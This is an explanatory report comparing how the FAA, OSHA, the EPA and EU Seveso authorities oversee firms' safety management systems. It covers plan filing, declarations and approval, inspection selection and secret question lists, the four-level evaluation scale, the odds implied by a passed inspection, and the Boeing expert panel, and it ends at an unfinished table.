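| Risk management: control | Moves the route away from the line, after talking it over with employees or other operators | The new route and a record of the discussion |
| Safety assurance | Tracks flights or audits the new procedure to check that pilots follow it | Further notes in the same notebook |
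| Safety promotion | Tells every pilot about the line and the new route | A memo at check-in, perhaps also an email |

A risk matrix is a grid of severity against likelihood, and each cell shows whether the firm may accept the risk. A small company can rate severity and likelihood in words, without calculation, and its entire safety management system (SMS) could consist of a one-page policy, a notebook and some memos. A larger firm might need databases and several layers of analysis. The FAA's Part 5 allows for both kinds of system by requiring an SMS appropriate to the firm's "size, scope, and complexity".

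The example shows that a small SMS is possible, but the hazard is unusually simple to handle. A pilot saw it, everyone can picture the accident, and a cheap control removes most of the danger. The FAA calls this risk assessment easy. A notebook is less likely to help with a hazard that builds up slowly, such as tired pilots or a maintenance contractor who has begun to cut corners, because the company would first have to notice a pattern with only four pilots to report it.

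The new route also needs checking, because it may bring the helicopters closer to other traffic or higher ground. The FAA's example does not include that check, although the agency mentions substitute risks (risks that a control introduces) elsewhere in the preamble.

### Hazard notices to other firms

The 2024 rule requires a firm that identifies a hazard to notify any "interfacing person" who, as far as the firm knows, could address it. The term covers only those who contribute to the safety of the firm's products or services, such as its repair station, its airports or the manufacturer of its aircraft. The FAA expects that firms will therefore notify only organisations they already have a relationship with. The power company in the example could mark the line, but it probably does not qualify as an interfacing person.

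The FAA gives a separate example for this duty. An air ambulance operator investigates why one of its helicopters nearly flew into the ground and finds that the terrain warning is sometimes barely audible. It examines the wiring, sees no damage, and suspects a fault in design or production. The helicopter's manufacturer tells the operator that a previous owner added the warning unit under a supplemental type certificate, which is the FAA's approval to modify an existing design. The operator then notifies the certificate holder, the unit's manufacturer, leaving out the crew's names and any confidential details.

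The operator does not have to warn other helicopter companies that use the same unit, because they contribute nothing to the safety of its flights. Those companies face the same risk, but they will hear of it through this channel only if the manufacturer tells them. A firm under Part 5 must investigate any notice it receives, but the FAA declined to extend Part 5 to holders of supplemental type certificates, saying it lacked the information to justify doing so. The firm that receives the notice in the FAA's example may therefore have no duty under Part 5 to investigate it, though other FAA rules on reporting defects still apply.

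### Why manufacturers must describe their organisation

A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, and a production certificate approves its manufacture. Part 5 now covers companies that hold a production certificate and either the type certificate for the same product or a licence to it. It also covers designers that license their type certificates to other companies.

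Congress had ordered much of this in December 2020, after the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Authorities from several countries had reviewed the aircraft's flight control system and recommended that manufacturers have a safety function, such as an SMS, that is independent of their design organisation.

These companies must write an organisational system description, which summarises their processes for design, certification, production and the continued safety of aircraft in service. Holders of production certificates already had to describe their organisation to the FAA, but holders of type certificates did not. The FAA feared that some companies would therefore conclude that an SMS applied only to production.

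A miscalibrated tool on an assembly line, another of the FAA's examples, may affect some of the aircraft built with it, and the manufacturer can trace and repair them. But a design error is present in every aircraft, even if the factory makes no mistakes. The system description is evidence that the company's SMS covers design work, but not that any particular design is sound.

The FAA first proposed that every firm under Part 5 write a system description, including a list of all the organisations that contribute to the firm's safety. Manufacturers replied that the list would change constantly. The FAA agreed that a large company's list might include thousands of names, and dropped the requirement for one. It also excused airlines, charter operators and air tour operators from writing the description, reasoning that their existing FAA documents already contain the information.

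One commenter had argued for removing the system description requirement to match Annex 19 more closely. But ICAO has since decided, in Amendment 2, that every organisation that needs an SMS must support it with a system description that identifies its relevant interfaces with other organisations. The United States may have to notify ICAO of a difference by 26 October 2026, unless it treats its operators' existing documents as equivalent.

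### Processes without prescribed studies

PSM prescribes how a firm studies its hazards, but Part 5 does not. The FAA describes Part 5 as a basic set of processes that leaves the methods to the firm, so the air tour company may assess its power line hazard by brainstorming. Business aviation groups still called Part 5 too prescriptive for small operators, but most of their complaints were about documents and management roles.

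Part 5 can work without a list of studies because it is a small part of a much larger rulebook. The FAA certifies designs, production and operators under other regulations, and an SMS does not excuse a firm from any of them. ICAO calls compliance with such rules the foundation of a firm's SMS. The SMS is meant to catch risks that the other rules miss. OSHA had less regulation to build on when it wrote PSM, and it put the studies and the reference to outside engineering standards into the rule itself. The same four components would probably achieve much less in an industry that had neither a larger rulebook nor these requirements.

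## Filing, declaration, acceptance and approval

An American chemical plant may run for years before any official reads its hazard analysis, while a large new plant in Europe must send the authorities a safety report before it opens. Both firms document how they manage safety, but their regulators see the documents at different times, and the regulators' responses have different legal effects. Chemical and aviation regulators use six arrangements, which the table lists roughly in order of how much the regulator does before letting the firm proceed.

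| Arrangement | What the firm does | What the regulator examines before operation starts | Legal effect of the regulator's answer | If the regulator is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept on site (chemical plants under OSHA) | Keeps its records and shows them on request | Nothing | There is no answer unless an inspector finds a violation | The plant operates |
| Filed (EPA risk management plans) | Submits a plan | Nothing | Filing is not approval | The plant operates |
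| Declared (existing charter and air tour operators) | Declares that its SMS meets Part 5 | Nothing, since the firm already flies | The FAA need not answer | The firm keeps flying |
| Accepted (airlines under the 2015 rule) | Submits a plan, then builds the SMS | Nothing, since the airline already flies; the FAA reviewed the plan and then the system | The SMS met the rule as it then stood | The airline's deadline still ran |
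| Plan approved (aircraft manufacturers) | Submits a plan, then builds the SMS | A new manufacturer's plan must reach the FAA before certification | The firm must build the SMS that the plan describes | The firm's deadline still runs |
| Examined (Seveso safety reports) | Submits a report on the site and its SMS | The whole report, if the site is new | The authority sends conclusions and must prohibit use if the measures are seriously deficient | Silence does not count as approval |

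The order from filing to approval is a weak guide to how much the regulator learns. The FAA may read a manufacturer's plan before the system it describes exists, whereas an OSHA inspector at a plant sees the actual system.

### Records on site and plans on file

Under the PSM rule, a firm does its own studies and starts up when it is satisfied, without sending OSHA anything. OSHA sees the studies if an inspector visits. After an explosion, the firm cannot argue that OSHA had its hazard analysis for years and never objected.

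There are good practical reasons to leave the records at the plant. A firm has to update them whenever it changes a chemical, a procedure or a piece of equipment, so a copy in Washington would soon be out of date. An inspector on site can also compare a procedure with the pipework it describes. But OSHA cannot compare plants' analyses from its offices, so it must choose which plants to visit on other grounds.

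Facilities that use certain toxic or flammable substances must submit a risk management plan to the EPA, as Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* explains. A large plant does similar studies for the EPA and OSHA, keeps them on site and sends the EPA the plan. It can operate without waiting for the EPA's approval.

Filing is still useful because people outside the plant can read the plan. The EPA made the plans public from the start, in 1996. In 1999, according to Mondaq, Congress restricted access to one part, the analysis of a release's possible effects outside the plant. A fire chief or a neighbour can learn something about a plant even if no inspector has visited it.

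The programme also has legal force through operating permits under Title V of the Clean Air Act, which bring together a facility's duties under the Act. The EPA can object to a state-issued permit, and the public can petition it to do so. In September 2026 the EPA excluded the Act's General Duty Clause, a broad obligation to prevent accidental releases, from these permits. They still cover the accident-prevention regulations, according to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review* (2026).

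How much of the filed plans the public will see is now in dispute. Under the EPA's 2024 amendments, plants must give the public information about chemical hazards on request from 10 May 2027. Some must also bring in outside auditors from that date, and new requirements for the plans apply a year later (dates from Mondaq). In February 2026 the EPA proposed to drop the duty to answer requests and rely on its own online database instead. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), the EPA would remove the database's map and let users search only by county or facility name. A parent looking for plants near a school would have to work through a list for the whole county. The EPA says this balances public access against the security of the sites.

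The EPA proposed either abolishing the new requirement for outside audits or limiting it to plants with two reportable accidents in five years and ending it after ten years. The agency wants to undo the existing rule, but plants have to prepare for its May 2027 deadlines until the EPA issues a final rule.

### Declarations from charter operators

Charter and air tour operators that were already in business when the FAA extended Part 5 must send the agency a declaration of compliance by 28 May 2027. The National Air Transportation Association (NATA), which represents charter firms, warned its members in a *Member Update* (2024) that the declaration is the "culmination" of the work, so an operator must have a working safety management system before sending it.

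The FAA need not reply to the declaration. According to its 2024 preamble, the declaration documents that the operator has developed and implemented an SMS, and the agency will assess compliance during routine surveillance. An operator that submits a declaration without a working system is therefore in breach from the deadline onwards, even if no one notices. Compared with OSHA's arrangement, this gives the FAA a list of the firms that claim to comply, and a dated claim that an inspector can later check against the records.

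New operators face a stricter test. The FAA had proposed that they file a statement of compliance too, but dropped the idea because it will assess an applicant's SMS as part of certification. A firm that applies today has to satisfy the FAA before its first paid flight, while a competitor certified before May 2024 had three years to build an SMS and then declares its own compliance. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, but the alternative was to review every existing operator at once or ground those still waiting for review.

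Several aviation groups, including NATA, asked the FAA to phase in the requirement, arguing that operators would have no chance to consult the agency beforehand and could unknowingly violate it. The FAA declined, but it pointed to the longer deadline and said operators could still contact it for help.

The FAA also refused to let anyone else's approval replace its own judgement, though operators can still hire consultants. The National Business Aviation Association had asked it to recognise safety management systems certified by third parties and to create a programme of approved consultants. The FAA replied that neither outside certification nor membership of its own voluntary programme replaces the duty to meet Part 5.

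### Why the FAA stopped accepting airlines' revised systems

In its original rule for airlines, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the FAA gave each airline six months from the day the rule took effect to submit an implementation plan, and three years from the same day to put its SMS in place. The FAA was to approve the plans within the first twelve months and judge the finished systems later.

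The FAA had counted 90 airlines in January 2012. If all of them had filed on the last permitted day, it would have had six months to approve 90 plans, or 15 a month. A third of the airlines had ten aircraft or fewer and a tenth had more than 270, so one template would not have suited them all. Airlines and trade groups doubted that the agency could review so many plans consistently. Some complained that it had no timetable to meet, and FedEx suggested a three-month limit or accepting the plans without formal approval. The final rule included a date for approval, but since the three years ran from the start, a late answer from the FAA would have left the airline less time.

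Early review could show an airline that it had misread a requirement before it hired or trained staff, a benefit that none of the cheaper arrangements offers. The FAA supplied free software in which an airline could draft its plan and, if it wished, have the agency comment before submission. In the trial programme that preceded the rule, 55 airlines used the software to build their SMSs.

Airlines whose systems the FAA had already validated in the trial still had to compare them with the final rule, look for gaps and submit a plan. The FAA also gave no automatic credit for widely used industry audits and quality standards, because it had not reviewed those systems itself.

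In 2024 the FAA added several duties to Part 5, including the code of ethics, hazard notices to other firms and an explicit promise that employees can report without fear of reprisal. The final rule required airlines to make the resulting changes to their SMSs by 28 May 2025, but dropped a proposal that they submit the changes for acceptance. Airlines must show the FAA on request that they comply, so the agency considered a separate submission unnecessary and said it would check the changes with its existing oversight methods. According to the FAA's *Significant Changes to Part 5* (2024), dropping acceptance brought airlines into line with charter and air tour operators and with new applicants.

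The reasoning is sound for additions of this size. Every airline had an accepted SMS by then, and the FAA would have learned little about how managers behave from reading a new paragraph on ethics. Understaffing may also have contributed, since commenters had said the agency's local offices were critically short of staff, but the FAA did not give that as a reason.

Airlines do not have to file a declaration of compliance, so a revised airline SMS now reaches the FAA much as a chemical plant's records reach OSHA. But the FAA already oversees airlines routinely and still has to approve or accept many of their other documents. In 2015 it said the SMS rule would not change those processes. For example, if an airline's risk assessment leads to a new procedure for flying in dangerous weather, the airline still submits the change to its operating manual to the FAA in the usual way.

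### Plans first for aircraft manufacturers

The FAA still requires manufacturers to submit an implementation plan before their SMS is running. Existing manufacturers had to submit theirs by 28 November 2024, six months after the rule took effect, and must have the SMS running by 28 May 2027. The plan must be based on the organisational system description and describe the policies, processes or procedures the company will use to meet each part of the rule.

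A company applying for a new production certificate must submit its plan during certification, or the FAA will not issue the certificate. The FAA told applicants who feared they would need a finished SMS by then that submitting the plan is the only Part 5 condition, and that they have 36 months from submission to build the system. A firm that submitted its plan on 1 October 2026 would have until 1 October 2029, and could produce aircraft for much of that time without a complete SMS. It would still have to meet the FAA's separate rules on design and production quality.

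Under the final rule, the 36 months start when the company submits its plan. If the FAA takes a year to respond, the company must either wait and lose a third of its time or start building a system that the FAA may ask it to change. The FAA had first proposed to give applicants one year from its approval of the plan, so each month of delay at the agency would have postponed the company's deadline by a month.

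### How European authorities answer a safety report

The Seveso directives require an authority to examine more before a site opens than the FAA's or OSHA's SMS rules do. The operator of a new upper-tier site must send the authority a safety report a reasonable time before construction or operation begins. The authority examines the report and tells the operator its conclusions. The Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)* (2012) describes this sequence for Seveso II, and Seveso III keeps it.

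If the operator's measures for preventing or limiting a major accident are seriously deficient, the member state must prohibit the site from operating. If the operator has failed to send a report, the state may prohibit operation. The operator can appeal against a prohibition in either case. The operator's duty to prove that it has taken the necessary measures continues even after favourable conclusions.

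The directive gives the authority a "reasonable period" to respond rather than a fixed number of days, and does not treat silence as consent. An operator can therefore have finished its plant and done what the directive asks, but still be waiting for the authority's conclusions.

Nearly all operators submit their reports. In 2002, 93% of the 3,278 upper-tier sites in the 15 member states of the time had done so, and by 2008 the share was 98% of 4,528 sites in a larger union. These figures don't show how carefully anyone read the reports. Emergency plans are better evidence, because authorities need information from the reports to draw up a plan for the area around each site. The authorities lagged well behind the operators for several years. In 2005 more than 93% of upper-tier operators had filed a report, but only 68.1% of sites had a plan. That share reached 91.3% by the end of 2008, after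 the European Commission had called the earlier levels unacceptably low.

Existing plants that Seveso II covered for the first time had until February 2002 to send a report, and they kept operating in the meantime. As with charter operators, the full check before operation applies only to newcomers.

### When an early answer is worth its cost

Prior examination is most valuable where a mistake would be expensive to undo. Suppose a firm wants to build a solvent store 200 metres from a school. An official who reads the safety report before construction can ask for the tanks to go at the far end of the site, and the firm only has to change a drawing. After construction, moving the tanks could cost millions, and the authority would face pressure to accept the risk. Similarly, if an aircraft manufacturer leaves its design department out of its SMS, someone at the FAA could spot the gap in the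 plan in an afternoon, while an inspector who mostly visits the assembly line might miss it for years.

One drawback of reviewing plans is that it takes staff time, which the regulator has to allocate by deadline rather than by where the danger is greatest. While reviewers are reading adequate plans, they can't visit firms that have stopped following theirs.

Approval may also give a document official credibility. After an accident, the firm can point out that the regulator approved its system, and the officials who approved it may be slow to call it inadequate. None of these agencies has published a measure of this effect, but the FAA's position on consultants suggests that it sees the risk. It won't endorse any product or approve any service in advance, and it repeats that the operator remains responsible for compliance.

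A declaration works best for small firms with simple systems. The air tour company with two helicopters, for instance, could base its safety policy on an FAA sample. An official would learn almost nothing from reading that policy, but an hour with the company's four pilots would show whether they know about the power line and have changed their route. The FAA loses little by skipping the paperwork for such firms, as long as an inspector eventually visits. Charter groups doubt that it has enough trained inspectors for these visits. If the first visit comes five years after the declaration, the FAA will have relied on the operator's word until then.

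## What inspectors examine and what a passed inspection shows

Even an inspector on site does not have time to check every document against the equipment and the staff, so how much a passed inspection shows depends on what the inspector chose to examine. OSHA, the European authorities and the FAA choose what to examine in different ways.

### How OSHA inspects a chemical plant

OSHA at first intended to examine a plant's whole system at once. Its enforcement instructions, *29 CFR 1910.119, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1994), made the main method a "program-quality-verification" inspection, a broad, open-ended review by a trained team. These reviews took so much staff time that each region was to propose only five candidates a year. OSHA later said it had carried out very few.

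In 2007 OSHA turned to narrower inspections, beginning with refineries. Under its *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007), inspectors worked through specific questions about particular equipment and procedures. OSHA had typically found that refineries and large chemical plants had extensive process safety documents but did not implement them adequately, so it told inspectors to concentrate on implementation. The programme reached every eligible refinery under federal jurisdiction, but each inspection still used a lot of staff time. OSHA therefore tried a lighter version at other chemical plants in 2009, and since 2017 a single programme has covered both refineries and chemical plants.

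OSHA's *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017) explains how the agency chooses plants to inspect. OSHA lists plants using the risk management plans filed with the EPA, the industry codes for explosives and fireworks makers, its own records of past process safety management (PSM) violations, and local offices' knowledge. It then assigns plants to each office in random order. About 45% of the planned inspections outside refineries go to chemical manufacturers, 25% to sites where ammonia for refrigeration is probably the only covered chemical, and 30% to the rest. Refineries have a separate national target.

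OSHA drops from its list any plant it has inspected under the programme within the past three years, but it has no deadline for returning. It must also skip employers with ten or fewer staff if their industry loses fewer workdays to injury than the national average. Congress's spending laws set this exemption, which makes more sense for everyday accidents than for explosions. OSHA can inspect a plant at any time after a complaint or accident.

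At the opening meeting, the inspector asks managers which catastrophic releases could happen and what prevents them. The first batch of documents covers the whole site and includes three years of injury records, a list of covered units with the largest quantity of each chemical, process diagrams, the emergency plan and the arrangements for contractors. The inspector then walks around the plant to compare it with what the managers described. The inspector also considers corroded pipes, leaks, trailers parked close to a process, and anything that workers or their representatives point out.

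The team leader next chooses a unit, which may be one process or a section of a large one. The choice depends on the chemicals, the age of the equipment, past incidents, open items from audits, and the views of the lead operator and worker representatives. It should normally be one the programme has not examined before, although the leader may return to a more dangerous unit.

The inspector asks for the detailed file on that unit only at this point. It contains the piping diagrams, design codes, safe operating limits, incident reports, and the hazard analysis with its recommendations and the dates for acting on them. The firm also has to list everyone who operates the unit, with their shifts and supervisors. Inspectors can then choose their own interviewees, including night-shift workers a manager might not have suggested.

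If the inspector finds many deficiencies, or signs of trouble outside the chosen unit, the local OSHA director may agree to expand the inspection. The inspector also checks whether the firm has corrected any PSM violations from the previous six years and examines contractors working on or next to the unit.

### The unpublished questions

OSHA takes the questions for the chosen unit from what it calls dynamic lists. It updates them from time to time and keeps them on its internal network, where inspectors can see a new list about a week before it takes effect. In the refinery programme, OSHA planned to change the selection every two to four weeks. After a new enforcement directive appeared in 2024, EHS Daily Advisor's *Back to Basics* reported that the lists were still secret.

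OSHA withholds the questions to protect the integrity of the inspections, because a firm that knew the month's fifteen questions could prepare good answers to them. Inspectors using short lists also examine less of the plant than the old teams did, so they depend more on the firm not knowing where they will look. Undated slides on the refinery programme, hosted by the industry association PPSA, report that inspectors found hazards using the lists and were also led to many violations that were not on them.

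Secrecy about what inspectors ask makes a clean result harder to interpret. OSHA does not certify plants, so "passing" means only that the inspector cited no violation. A neighbour who learns that a refinery received no citation about its relief valves can't tell whether the valves were in order or the inspector didn't ask about them.

The current enforcement directive, CPL 02-01-065, doesn't answer that question either. It took effect in January 2024 and replaced the 1994 instructions. According to the North Carolina Department of Labor's *CPL 02-01-065* (2024), it consists of questions, some with a short scenario, followed by OSHA's interpretation of the rule. Nearly 30 of its 103 pages deal with whether the rule applies to a plant. AIHA's *OSHA Updates Enforcement Document for Process Safety Management Standard* (2024) reported that OSHA removed the old inspection checklist. The directive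 is guidance for OSHA's staff, not a regulation. It helps an inspector decide whether a fact is a violation, but the emphasis programme mostly determines which facts to look for.

### Seveso inspections run to a timetable

Article 20 of the European Union's Seveso III directive requires site visits no more than one year apart at upper-tier establishments and no more than three years apart at lower-tier ones. An authority can depart from these intervals if it bases its inspection programme on a systematic appraisal of the sites' hazards, which must consider at least the possible harm to people and the environment and each site's record of compliance. A well-run upper-tier site may therefore wait longer than a year. Every site is still on an inspection plan, whereas the timing of an American plant's inspection depends on a random list.

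Inspections must be sufficient for "a planned and systematic examination" of the site's systems, "whether of a technical, organisational or managerial nature". The inspector has to establish four things:

- the operator can demonstrate appropriate measures to prevent major accidents;
- the operator can demonstrate appropriate means of limiting their consequences, on and off the site;
- the safety report, or any other report, adequately reflects conditions at the site;
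- the operator has given the public the required information.

The third item links the visit to the examination of the safety report before the site opens. A report may describe an automatic shut-off valve that the operator has since bypassed, which an inspector would discover only on site. Inspections must not depend on receiving a report, so authorities can't postpone a visit because the report is late.

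The directive leaves the conduct of a visit largely to the member states. *Guidance on Inspections as Required by Article 18* (Papadakis and Porter, 1999), published by the European Commission's research centre, explains the inspection requirements of Seveso II, which Seveso III mostly carries over. It defines the basic purpose of an inspection as checking that a site achieves a high level of protection and "is capable of being maintained" at it. Judging whether a site can stay at that level requires a forecast, which a record of past compliance supports only in part.

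The guide requires the overall inspection programme to cover the technical, organisational and managerial systems at each site, but a single visit need not cover all three. It warns that examining them separately may make little sense in practice. If a pump fails because nobody has inspected it for six years, the inspector has to look at the pump, the maintenance schedule and the budget that left two maintenance jobs vacant. Inspectors' questions follow the seven matters an SMS must address, from organisation and personnel to audit and review.

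Papadakis and Porter also discuss when to inspect. If a visit is announced, the right engineers are available, and the authority can time it for a maintenance shutdown, when equipment is open, or for the operator's own audit. They also want authorities to make surprise visits where necessary. Reasons to give a site higher priority include near misses, complaints, a change of owner and major changes in staffing. Lower-tier sites need more fact-finding during the visit because they have less documentation.

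After a visit, a European authority has four months to send the operator its conclusions and the necessary actions, and must then ensure that the operator takes them within a reasonable period. If it finds an important breach, it must inspect again within six months. Its inspectors' reports should also state which parts of the site they examined. These rules make a European result easier to interpret than the absence of an OSHA citation, at least for a reader who can obtain the report. The appraisal exception weakens the rules, because an authority short of inspectors has a motive to conclude that its sites need fewer visits.

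### Aviation's four-level scale

Part 5 sets duties for firms but does not say how often inspectors must visit. The FAA checks an SMS during its routine surveillance, and inspectors use one set of questions about the design of a firm's processes and another about their performance. At the air tour company with the unmarked power line, the design questions concern the procedure for handling a reported hazard, and the performance questions concern what happened after the pilot reported the power line. An inspector could compare the company's notebook with recorded flight tracks.

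Aviation regulators also share a scale for judging how well a safety management system works. It comes from the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), where national regulators develop common methods. Under the group's *SMS Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2019), evaluators decide whether each of a series of indicators is present, suitable, operating or effective. The indicators are based on ICAO's Annex 19 and its safety management manual, and the result reflects both compliance and performance.

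The scale has spread to trucking, where Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR) uses the same four levels. NHVR's *SMS Framework* defines "present" as documented and in place, and "suitable" as appropriate to the size, nature, complexity and risks of the operation. An arrangement is "operating" if the firm has implemented it and uses it consistently, and "effective" if it also achieves its purpose.

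The scale's main advantage is that an evaluator cannot just record "yes". A two-helicopter company might buy a 200-page manual written for a large airline. The company's hazard reporting would then be present but hardly suitable, and not operating either if the pilots ignored the manual. The company would still get full marks on a compliance checklist with the question "Is there a hazard reporting procedure?"

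Applying the scale still takes judgement. Two evaluators may disagree about whether a reporting system that received three reports last year is effective, because the low number might mean that there are few hazards or that staff are afraid to report them. A regulator also has to decide which level is good enough. If it required every indicator to be effective on the first day, nearly every new system would fail, because nobody can tell whether a firm's controls work until they have been in use for a while.

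### What each kind of evidence can show

According to *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (2021) by MITRE, an American research organisation that advises government, audits against minimum requirements are needed to make sure that an SMS is complete, but a separate evaluation is needed to show whether it works in practice.

In the imaginary resin plant, each batch releases 6,000 megajoules of heat, and the cooling system can remove at most 1,500 megajoules an hour. The plant can therefore use its new catalyst safely only if it feeds the ingredients slowly enough for a batch to last at least four hours.

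| What the evidence shows | What an inspector might find | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | A signed change file that settles the five points, with a new procedure for a four-hour batch | The operators may ignore it |
| Staff follow it | Batch logs of four hours or more, and operators on every shift who know the feed rate | The procedure may leave out a different hazard |
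| The system finds hazards | The firm's own heat calculation, dated before startup | Managers may overrule such findings when they are expensive |
| The findings change decisions | Minutes in which managers give up the three-hour batch that was the reason for buying the catalyst | They may decide differently in a year when money is short |

The first row corresponds to "present" on the SM ICG scale and the second to "operating". The last two rows are evidence of "effective". To judge whether the contents of the file are "suitable", the inspector has to understand the chemistry.

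The evidence becomes harder to obtain further down the table. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a file exists, but checking the batch logs requires knowing that batch length matters, and the logs may be wrong. French and Steel, writing for accident investigators, note that maintenance and operating records are often incomplete or inaccurate, and that a record of a task being finished does not prove that anyone did it, or did it well. Electronic data from the reactor's temperature sensors would be better evidence than a handwritten log because an operator would find it harder to alter afterwards.

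Interviews fill some of the gaps. French and Steel rate interviews with working-level staff among the best sources on the causes of an accident, but warn that employees' relationships with their managers strongly influence their answers. Senior managers are also representing the company when they answer, and group interviews add social pressure. If an inspector asks night-shift workers about feed rates one at a time and then checks the sensor data, the two sources are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

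An inspector has the most difficulty checking whether a system finds hazards, because the hazards it missed are not in its files. The inspector can test this using an accident that happened elsewhere. If a similar plant had a runaway reaction last year, the inspector can ask for the hazard analysis and see whether the team considered that scenario before hearing about the accident. This works only for kinds of accident the inspector knows about.

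For the bottom row, the most useful files are those in which safety cost money, because any firm will accept a recommendation to repaint a warning sign. According to the slides on PPSA's site, refineries were not resolving the recommendations of their hazard analyses and audits at the rate expected of "large, sophisticated employers". An inspector could have found this by comparing the date of each recommendation with the date of the repair. Counting completed analyses would not have revealed it, because the refineries had identified and recorded the hazards.

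### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose a regulator knows nothing about a firm and gives it even odds of being competent. If the firm then passes an inspection, the regulator should become more confident, by an amount that depends on how often incompetent firms pass the same inspection.

Suppose inspectors check the documents of 200 firms, of which 100 are competent and 100 are not. Competent firms nearly always have their documents in order, so 95 of them pass. Documents are not very hard to write, and firms can buy them from consultants, so 80 of the incompetent firms pass too. Of the 175 firms that pass, 95 are competent, so passing raises the probability that a firm is competent from 50% to 54%.

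A check of actual operation is harder to pass for both competent and incompetent firms. Suppose 90 of 100 competent firms pass, with the other ten failing because of bad luck or a strict inspector, and 30 incompetent firms also pass. Then 90 of the 120 firms that pass, or 75%, are competent.

| Check | Competent firms that pass | Incompetent firms that pass | Chance that a firm is competent after a pass | After a failure |
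|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Actual operation | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

These numbers are invented. The share of incompetent firms that pass matters most and is the hardest to measure, because a regulator would need another way of knowing which firms are incompetent. The direction of the result does not depend on the exact figures. As long as firms find it easier to write a procedure than to follow it, a regulator will learn more by checking whether they follow their procedures than by reading them.

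In this example, failing the document check is stronger evidence than passing it. A firm that fails has only a 20% chance of being competent, because competent firms rarely fail. Document checks are therefore an inexpensive way to find the worst firms, but they are much less useful for confirming that the others are competent.

The numbers also give some support to OSHA's secrecy about its questions. If the questions leaked and incompetent firms could prepare, 60% of them might pass the check of operation instead of 30%. A pass would then raise the probability that a firm is competent to only 60%, instead of 75%. Repeat visits are more informative if they differ. A second pass on the check of operation would raise the probability from 75% to 90% if the two results were independent. Asking the same questions about the same unit would raise it much less, because a firm that fooled the inspector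 once could do so again in the same way. OSHA's preference for a different unit each time therefore makes sense.

The meaning of a passed inspection also depends on how many firms in the industry are competent. If 90% are, a passed document check raises the probability that a firm is competent to about 91%, and a passed check of operation raises it to about 96%. A regulator could report that nearly every firm with a clean inspection was competent, but this would mostly reflect the high share of competent firms before the inspections.

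The arithmetic leaves out two further limits on the result. It applies only to the unit the inspector saw, and a firm may run a good reactor and a neglected tank farm. It also applies only to the day of the visit. New owners can make the result out of date by cutting the maintenance staff by a third the next month, without breaking any rule an inspector has yet checked. This is presumably why Papadakis and Porter's list includes changes of ownership and staffing.

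### Boeing's accepted system

Boeing, for example, passed one kind of check and did badly on another. It set up an SMS under the FAA's voluntary programme before Part 5 covered manufacturers, and the FAA accepted it. In the December 2020 law that followed the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert panel to review the safety management and safety culture of large-airliner manufacturers to which the FAA delegates part of its certification work. The panel concentrated on Boeing and published its final report in February 2024.

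The panel's method at Boeing resembled a check of how the safety management system worked in practice much more than a check of documents. The panel reviewed over 4,000 pages of company documents, but it also drew on seven surveys, held more than 250 interviews and met employees at six Boeing sites. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing had the procedures, but the panel found that the company had not structured them to ensure all employees understood their role in the SMS. Procedures and training were complex and kept changing, which confused staff, especially across different sites and employee groups. The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. On the SM ICG scale, parts of the system were present, but there was serious doubt about whether they were suitable or operating.

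Other findings concerned whether employees would feel safe reporting problems. Some interviewees, including engineers who carry out certification work on the FAA's behalf while on Boeing's payroll, doubted that Boeing's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. The panel accepted that Boeing's reorganisation of these engineers' management had reduced the opportunities for interference, but concluded that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions on pay and the order of layoffs. Nobody could learn this by reading the reporting procedure.

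Under the invented percentages, a firm that passed the document check and then failed the check of operation would have about a 15% chance of being competent. Without the document check, the chance would be 12.5%, so the earlier pass would have added almost no evidence of competence. This calculation treats the panel's report as a simple failure, which is too crude for a company with many sites, and it treats FAA acceptance as a document check, though acceptance may have involved more than reading documents. But the case fits the general point that a regulator's acceptance of a system is weak evidence of how the staff use it.

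The case can't show how often this happens. Congress chose to look closely at large aircraft makers because of two crashes, and nobody has interviewed 250 people at each of the other firms in the voluntary programme. Some might have done as badly as Boeing, or much better. The panel's evidence was also stronger on whether employees understood and trusted the SMS than on whether the system had found hazards that Boeing would otherwise have missed.

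The report drew more attention because of an accident seven weeks before its publication. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA then limited Boeing's production. The expert panel did not investigate that accident, but it wrote that quality problems that became public during its review had increased its concern about whether Boeing's safety messages were reaching the whole workforce. The expert panel gathered most of its evidence from interviews and surveys during 2023, so hindsight about the blowout is unlikely to explain the main findings, though everyone it spoke to knew about the earlier crashes.

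An inquiry this deep took about a year for one company. OSHA gave up its open-ended inspections, which were far smaller, because it could do so few of them. A regulator that oversees hundreds of firms could use such an inquiry only occasionally, for instance at a firm whose accident record doesn't match its ordinary inspection results.

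## The expertise and staff regulators need

An inspector checks a guard rail by measuring its height and comparing it with the figure in the rule, so a trainee and a veteran should reach the same answer. No rule contains the right answer for a hazard analysis. Suppose the team at the resin plant considered sixty things that could go wrong and wrote "existing safeguards adequate" beside each. The document is complete, but anyone who has sat through such studies would find it odd that the team found nothing to fix, and would start asking about the cooling system.

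An inspector needs enough chemistry to know that a faster reaction gives off heat faster, enough practice with hazard studies to recognise a weak one, and enough training in auditing to choose which of several thousand batch logs to read. An inspector also needs the standing to challenge managers. If a plant manager turned down a bigger relief valve because of its cost, the inspector has to ask why and keep asking, which is hard for someone who has never worked in a plant.

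Inspectors also have little time. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals Standard* (2026), an estimate of the rule's paperwork, assumes that staff at a complex new plant spend 236 hours on their first hazard analysis. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, replied that its members' most complex analyses take 32 days on average, and in one case 180. An inspector has to judge the result during a visit that also covers other elements of the rule.

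### OSHA's three levels of inspector

OSHA's 2017 programme for chemical plants grades inspectors by the courses they have completed and the process safety inspections they have joined.

| Level | Courses | Earlier inspections | What the inspector may judge |
|---|---|---|---|
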